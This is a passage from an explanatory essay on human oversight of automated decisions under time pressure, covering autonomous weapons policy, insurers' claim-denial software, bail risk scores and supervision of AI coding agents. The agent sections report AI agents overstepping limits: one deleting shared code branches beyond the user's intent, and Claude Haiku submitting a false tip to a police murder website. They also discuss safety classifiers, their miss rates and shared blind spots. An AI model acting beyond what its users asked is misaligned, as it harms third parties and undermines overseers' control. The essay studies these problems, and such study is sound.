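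The US also uses AI to help select targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many officers can review targets simultaneously and planners can prepare them long before a war. In the war's early days, US forces also mistakenly hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. More time for approval might not have revealed the mistake, but someone could have checked the label before the war, without time pressure.

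### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both types to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

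The phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 the US told the UN that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* lists the time available among the factors, along with the weapon's function, its surroundings and the ways it might fail.

The directive requires developers to test the weapon against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. Operators need training, clear information about what the system is doing, and a clear procedure for switching its functions off. These rules let a commander exercise judgement by setting limits beforehand, without approving each shot.

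Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The table shows the main exceptions.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | No |
| Supervised defence of staffed bases, vehicles or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks | Machine, while an operator can stop it | No, if the targets are objects |
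| Supervised defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | Machine, while an operator can stop it | No, if the targets are objects |
| Other autonomous weapons that use lethal force | Machine | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need |

A time-critical attack corresponds to the time test because it leaves too little time for someone to approve each shot. A saturation attack corresponds to the volume test because it involves too many weapons at once. The exception covers incoming missiles and drones, not people, and it removes only the senior review, so human judgement is still required.

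Supervision also has a deadline, because under the directive the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If an interceptor reaches its target in 15 seconds and the operator needs 20 to recognise a mistake, he can prevent the next launch but can't save the aircraft already under attack.

The directive doesn't require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that there has always been one under the directive. It permits weapons that select and attack targets while a person only supervises, and with senior approval it can permit weapons that nobody supervises.

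The strictest rules mostly don't apply to software that proposes targets to an officer, because the officer formally selects the target, even if he takes only 20 seconds to do it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system. That would bring target selection under closer review, which seems sensible because a mistake on a target list can lead to a strike whichever weapon is used.

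On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned the defence secretary that a hasty revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

A Senate committee has proposed putting much of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft would require a way to intervene, manual control if the system fails, and records of how the system selected targets. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such safeguards in the annual defence bill.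 Written rules may not be enough, though, as NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported the same month that a congressional watchdog had found Pentagon projects did not always closely follow its existing AI guidelines.

### Does speed rule out the person or the weapon?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that requiring human approval can mean defeat. If 30 missiles approach a ship and its crew can assess only five in time, the other 25 get through. An opponent can also gain an advantage by removing people from its decisions. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2016 that the US might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. If jamming cuts off an operator's contact with a drone, the operator can't approve anything, however much time there is. Just Security describes a Russian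 drone, the V2U, that can reportedly select and attack targets without radio control.

Opponents argue that an attack shouldn't go ahead if nobody has time to make the judgements the law of war requires. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Two automatic systems might also respond to each other's moves and escalate a clash before either government understands it. Enemies have no common authority that could pause both sides' weapons in the way a financial exchange can pause trading for everyone.

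The opponents' argument is strongest when holding fire is an option. A commander can usually postpone an attack on a house until someone has checked the target, but a ship's crew facing an incoming missile may die if they hold fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in 2021. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the others by type of target, place and duration. Missile defence could continue under those rules.

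Attackers can face real deadlines too, because a mobile missile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes. A commander could approve strikes on launchers in a certain area in advance, but the weapon would then have to tell a launcher from a civilian lorry. Pre-authorised limits work better over open sea, where fewer things could be mistaken for a target. Even in air defence, the limits have to fit the circumstances, and the criteria in the Patriot computer did not. A reviewer who has enough time may still simply follow the machine, a risk that researchers have studied with simulated drone strikes.

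### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The expert group that leads the talks decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control.

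In September 2025, 42 countries told the expert group in a joint statement (cited by The Cove, an Australian Army website) that its draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Two months later, 156 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution supporting progress towards an agreement. Five voted against it, including the US and Russia. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that countries in the international talks still had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Just Security wrote that summer that the main goals remained unmet, partly because of that disagreement.

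## Insurance reviewers and judges: decisions that can wait

Insurance reviewers and judges mostly work to deadlines that their own organisations set. When an insurer decides whether to pay for a blood test a patient has already had, an hour's delay does no harm, so a person should have time to check the machine's recommendation.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. According to internal records, its doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is far less than the 20 seconds Israeli officers described spending on each suspected militant.

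Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx software flagged claims that didn't match a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took ten seconds.

The value test explains why Cigna wanted such a system. Refusing a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Having a doctor study each file would have wiped out that saving.

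Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and never denies care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a refusal.

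A list can't cover every patient's case, though a doctor may learn little more from the patient's file if the policy is sound and the codes are right. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients persist like this, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

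Cigna could have given its doctors more time. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, reported that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision on whether to approve care in advance. At that rate, 300,000 claims would have kept about 63 doctors busy full-time for two months. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that even four minutes was too short. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PxDx, objected that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and make medicine more expensive.

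### The doctor who pushes the button

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by approving the refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicts what the plan clearly states.

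California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation by claiming that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm.

At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, and found that three of them could not challenge PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their claims. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026. They expected to argue until March 2027 about whether the case could proceed as a class action.

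California has since tightened its law with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds, but the statute sets no minimum time for the review.

### When reviewers may not disagree

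UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need, for example in a nursing facility after a fall. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

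The company denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that staff use the program as a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Potter, however, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under such a rule, a reviewer with a whole day to spend on a case might still not be free to disagree with the program.

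The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. The figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 refusals would not be reviewed again. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

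The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using the program in 2019. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and how the company evaluated the staff who used it. The court has not yet decided whether the program replaced doctors' judgement.

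Appeals correct few refusals in other private Medicare plans too. In 2023, according to Potter, these plans refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. They could have appealed the other 2.8 million refusals but did not.

### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs mainly for older people, has rarely required prior authorisation (approval before treatment). On 1 January 2026 it began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Doctors there need prior authorisation for procedures such as steroid injections in the spine, and private companies use AI to review the requests. The argument for the trial is that Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*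 (Yaver, 2026) explains this argument but opposes the trial because it delays care.

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that a human clinician must review every refusal. But the AI companies can earn a share of the money saved when Medicare doesn't pay, which gives them a reason to refuse. They lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but that does little to deter them if few patients appeal.

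The first results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that during the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% compared with other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the trial didn't change significantly. Most patients gain little from the targeted services, so part of this reduction is probably an improvement. But the study counted procedures, so we can't tell from it how many of the patients who went without them would have benefited.

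The trial has also caused delays. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. These describe widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days. Between January and March, Medicare wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals. Health officials told Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs.

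### Risk scores for judges in Dane County

When police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest someone, a judge soon has to decide whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require a deposit of cash bail first. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a fixed formula much simpler than recent AI, is meant to help with this choice. It uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

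In a randomised trial of the PSA, court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
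| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the recommendation followed it slightly more often, but they required cash bail about as often as before. To find out whether their decisions improved, the researchers had to count how often judges released someone without bail who then offended, and how often they required bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The second error cannot be identified in any single case, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without bail.

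Randomisation gets around this problem. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without bail, so the unknown share cancels out when the groups are compared:

*change in error rate = change in the share released without bail who offend − change in the share released without bail who don't*

In an invented example, judges without the scores release 750 of every 1,000 people without bail, and 150 of those released offend. Judges with the scores also release 750, but 140 offend. The share of all people who are released and offend falls by one percentage point, and the share who are released and don't offend rises by one, so the error rate falls by two points.

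In the trial, the PSA scores made no statistically significant difference to judges' errors for any of the three risks. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judges, but models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

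These are interim results from one county. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the experiment the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in court. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer trial in Utah. The Dane County result is still easy to believe, because the PSA summarises a criminal record and the judges already had other information about each case.

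### Hearing people and giving reasons

A hearing can bring out facts that no record contains. If the record shows that a defendant missed a court date, he can explain that he was in hospital, and the prosecutor can check. His lawyer can point out that an old conviction belongs to someone with the same name. The judge must also consider the defendant's ties to the community, and can add conditions such as drug testing or an order to stay away from the alleged victim. This takes time, and a busy court may allow only a few minutes.

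A prediction also doesn't settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. The PSA's second formula includes the county's tolerance for risk, which in effect sets a pre-authorised limit. A judge can still decide that the limit is wrong for a particular defendant.

Reasons give the losing side something to challenge. When Cigna's second doctor wrote that van Terheyden had no documented deficiency, van Terheyden could respond that he had needed the test to document one. A score of 5 out of 6 is harder to dispute. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence, and required them to explain which other factors support the sentence. This makes a poor decision easier to appeal, though a judge who has just followed the score can usually find other reasons afterwards.

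### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

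In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided whether to grant the loan. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign at the end. By the same reasoning, a 1.2-second signature probably wouldn't count as a human decision.

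Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in courts, credit scoring, public benefits and health insurance pricing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed here.

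Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A person can't oversee a system effectively without enough time, and European data protection authorities have said that human involvement under Article 22 must be more than a token gesture. But a regulator would have to show that the time was too short for that decision. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce but easy to evade, because a reviewer could open a file and wait.

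How often reviewers disagree with the machine may be a better indicator. In Dane County, judges who saw the PSA's recommendation departed from it in about a quarter of cases. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that a review is good. But if a doctor signs thousands of refusals and never rejects one, either the software is almost perfect or the doctor isn't checking the refusals.

### The cost of waiting

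Slower decisions also do harm, even when they are correct. Someone in jail may lose a job while a judge considers whether to release him, which is one reason the US Constitution generally requires a judge to review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours. A patient may spend weeks in pain before an insurer approves an injection. A family waiting for benefits may fall behind on the rent.

If an office receives even slightly more requests than its staff can properly review, the delays keep growing. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests a week and its staff can review 900. After 20 weeks, 2,000 people are waiting, and a new request takes more than two weeks to reach a reviewer. The managers can hire more staff, let reviewers spend less time on each request, or leave some decisions to software.

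Software can reduce the delay by approving some requests and leaving the rest to human reviewers, so that it never refuses anyone. If reviewers have 500 hours for 10,000 requests, they can spend three minutes on each. If software approves 8,500 immediately, they have 20 minutes for each of the other 1,500. California's law and the WISeR rules both allow this, since they require a health professional only for decisions against the patient. The insurer then pays for some unnecessary care, and some of that care may harm patients. A court that automatically released people with low risk scores would run a more serious risk, because some of those released would commit crimes.

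Insurers also have to let reviewers use the time that the software saves. Cigna's PxDx already approved matching claims automatically and sent doctors only the mismatches, but according to internal records the doctors still spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

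## Software engineers and security analysts: supervising AI agents

Most software work can wait until tomorrow. But engineers increasingly hand it to AI agents, which can run commands and edit files by themselves, and an engineer may run several at once. If four agents each take an action every ten seconds, the engineer has 2.5 seconds to check each action and no time for anything else. No single action is urgent, but the engineer still fails the volume test because there are too many to check. Security analysts supervise similar software, and an attacker often sets their deadline.

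### How approval prompts work

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

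With approval prompts, the agent has to stop before running such a command and show its text to the developer. The developer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask about similar commands. To refuse this one, the developer has to notice that it affects the shared server. Developers can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance, or turn the prompts off entirely.

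In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company published figures on what users do with these choices.

| What users do | How often |
|---|---|
| Approve a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Reject a plan that the agent presents for approval | 39% of plans |
| Start with the prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Have ever switched them off, or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands | 62% of users |

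A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. The rejected plans also show that users object when they have something meaningful to judge.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk.

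Experienced users seem to supervise agents less by approving each action (in the loop) and more by watching and interrupting (on the loop). According to a jc-aiwiki summary of an early 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

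### A classifier in place of the reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Another AI model, called a classifier, now decides whether an action may go ahead:

1. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no check.
2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and blocks if in doubt.
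3. If it blocks the action, it looks again and reasons through the case before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous.

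In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have caught 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

An earlier test on real mistakes was less favourable. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of these real mistakes missed from 6.6% to 17%.

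Using one Claude model to check another may create a further weakness. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that models with the same origins tend to share blind spots, so a checker may overlook exactly the errors that the agent makes. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

*share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of other errors that it misses*

A hypothetical checker misses 10% of errors in general but 30% of those made by an agent built on the same model. If the agent makes 200 dangerous errors a year, the checker misses 60 of them instead of 20. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the planted commands and 17% of Claude's real mistakes, which fits this pattern. But the two tests used different kinds of commands at different times, so the gap may have other causes.

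### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's warning about fading skills to the supervision of AI agents and describe three kinds of damage.

Alert fatigue first weakens supervisors' attention. Developers then lose skill as they write less code themselves. In one study, experienced developers grew distant from the code they had to review, treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, future models may learn to write reassuring summaries that discourage checking.

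The evidence for lost skill comes mostly from other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite a Polish study of colonoscopies, in which doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but other things may have changed over the same months. They also cite a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a chatbot, which is weak evidence about reviewing commands. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, since the testers' performance fell within a session, but it can't show lasting harm. The distinction matters because a break can restore attention but not a skill that someone no longer practises.

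The proposed remedies fall partly to the companies that build agents and partly to those that use them. Developers could design an agent to:

- finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole, instead of asking about every command;
- leave routine checks to software;
- have the user record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.

Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have engineers regularly do some of the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding volume of output alone and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the agent's work.

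Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This may be the most useful idea, because it measures how often reviewers catch errors. A reviewer who catches three of 20 planted commands isn't providing much oversight, whatever the company's procedures require. But planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the system.

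Sceptics reply that people will adapt, as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This is a good answer about the volume of commands, since practice won't enable anyone to read one in 2.5 seconds. It is less clear that lost skill must weaken oversight, because reviewers may develop different skills, such as spotting a bad plan.

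### When an attacker sets the pace

A developer can pause an agent and read for an hour, but a security analyst often can't, because an attacker who has broken into one computer will try to reach others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time this takes "breakout time". It reported an average of 48 minutes for criminal groups in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds.

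CrowdStrike has long recommended that defenders detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and contain it within 60. A team that took the full hour would be too late to contain the average attack of 2025. Many organisations take far longer. In the intrusions that Mandiant, another security company, investigated in 2024, attackers went undetected for a median of 11 days. Both companies sell faster defence, and Mandiant's clients may have had worse breaches than most, but correcting for this would not plausibly give a person time to stop an attacker who spreads in 27 seconds.

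Ghanem proposes pre-authorised limits, which he calls an "action envelope". The software acts immediately within these limits. A supervisor can stop it and later checks a sample of its actions. The software needs approval for any action outside the envelope. If such an action can't wait for approval, the software must not take it, even if the attacker then succeeds.

An action belongs inside if the organisation can undo it soon enough, because a mistake then wastes some time and money instead of causing permanent damage. Ghanem also considers how much harm a wrong action would do, whether a person has time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind it. The table shows how he applies these criteria.

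| Action | Most independence allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking security alerts | Software acts alone | It changes nothing on the network |
| Blocking a suspicious source of traffic | Software acts within limits | The block expires automatically |
| Isolating a computer in active use by the business | Software acts within limits | Staff have tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
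| Testing an attack on a live system | A person approves | The approval names the target and sets a time limit |
| Changing the limits themselves | An accountable person decides | None; software may not do this |

Ghanem's formal rule is looser than his explanation. It lets software take an urgent action if the action is reversible *or* an independent check exists, so a good enough check could justify an irreversible action. Requiring all urgent actions to be reversible would be safer, since even a good check sometimes fails.

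### Isolating a computer or deleting an account

Suppose an attacker breaks into an office computer at 2:00 am and will reach a second one at 2:29. Software raises the alarm at 2:02. The analyst on duty is busy for another 20 minutes, then needs 15 to investigate, and so decides how to respond at 2:37, eight minutes too late.

The software can instead isolate the computer at 2:02 by cutting all its connections except the one to the security team. If the alarm is false, the analyst reconnects the computer at 2:37 and its user loses 35 minutes. Even if nine alarms in ten are false and each false alarm costs $100 in lost work, the nine together cost $900, usually far less than the damage from an attack that spreads.

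Suppose the attacker is using an employee's account. Deleting it would lock the attacker out, but it could also destroy files, access rights and evidence, some of them permanently. Suspending the account and ending its open sessions would also lock the attacker out, and an administrator can reverse both within minutes. Ghanem doesn't discuss this case, but his criteria would let an AI agent suspend the account and leave deletion to a person, who can take until the next day to decide. In many emergencies, looking for a reversible action with the same immediate effect makes the choice easier.

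The limits also have to cover how often the software may act. An attacker who learns the rule could trigger false alarms so that the software cuts off the company's own computers. A cap of, say, 20 isolations an hour would contain the damage. A hospital might also exempt the server that holds its medication records from isolation, because doctors need it within minutes.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

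On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. The update described new suspicious behaviour to look for, and CrowdStrike sent such descriptions to all its customers at once so that they had the latest protection. This one required 21 pieces of input, but the software already on the computers supplied only 20. A fault in CrowdStrike's automated check let the update through. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

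CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't run long enough to download the correction. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, which took some organisations days. Ghanem requires tested restoration because reversing an action quickly doesn't always undo its effects.

He would also release automatically written software fixes to a small group of computers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The remaining computers would have waited longer for the new protection, which matters if attackers are already using the method it detects. But even an hour's delay would probably have been worthwhile, because a computer that crashes at startup takes much longer to repair. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given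 customers more control over when they receive these updates.

### Stopping an agent and noticing a mistake

AI companies also need to be able to stop their own agents. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs the company's models run in research and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, it also stops the models' output. An agent that acts every five seconds could still take seven more actions before the halt. As with a trading kill switch, stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

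The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program has decided to intervene. A case at Anthropic shows how much longer it can take to notice a problem. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

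That is 81 days, or about 200,000 times as long as OpenAI's halt. The 81 days include any delay between noticing the tip and reporting it, so Anthropic may have found it sooner. The harm was small, because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. A faster halt wouldn't have helped, since submitting a form takes a single action. A limit set in advance would have helped, such as a rule that the agent may read outside websites but not submit anything to them.

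Passi and Singh reach a similar view in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They conclude that people can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. A stop button gives them only part of that control.

### Should a person still approve every action?

In 2026 companies and researchers disagreed about whether approval of each action should remain the standard. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that such approval no longer works as a real safeguard. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, said at a conference in June, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops" (Oreskovic, 2026, *How to run a company*). Anthropic says that auto mode is also safer in practice. Among sessions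 that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also benefits if its agents can run for longer without interruption.

Diya Jolly of the accounting software company Xero, however, told the same conference that agents can do a lot when a task has a clear right answer, but that it is hard to remove people from decisions that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to improve human review before treating its failure as inevitable. If an attacker finds a command that a classifier wrongly allows, the same command may work against every user, whereas human reviewers don't all make the same mistake.

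Ghanem proposes checking a sample of actions instead of approving each one when there are many, and predicts that this would catch more errors. He hasn't tested the prediction, and whether it holds depends on how tired the reviewers are. Suppose ten of 1,000 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who must approve each action before it runs, and who catches 5% of the dangerous ones, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, stops 0.5 on average. A reviewer who studies a random 100 actions and recognises 80% of the dangerous ones finds 0.8 on average. But at the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, reviewing every action would stop 1.4. Sampling also finds mistakes only after they have happened, so it can't prevent an irreversible deletion.

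The evidence is strong enough to stop requiring approval of every routine command by default, but not to stop requiring it for rare actions with serious consequences. Even Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own code and often runs three or four sessions in parallel. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches out of auto mode and checks each comment before it goes out.

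## Experiments on AI advice under time pressure

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Other researchers have varied the deadline instead, to see whether people short of time accept machine advice they would otherwise reject. The evidence that they do is fairly good for people solving puzzles online and mixed for professionals.

### Logic puzzles with a timer

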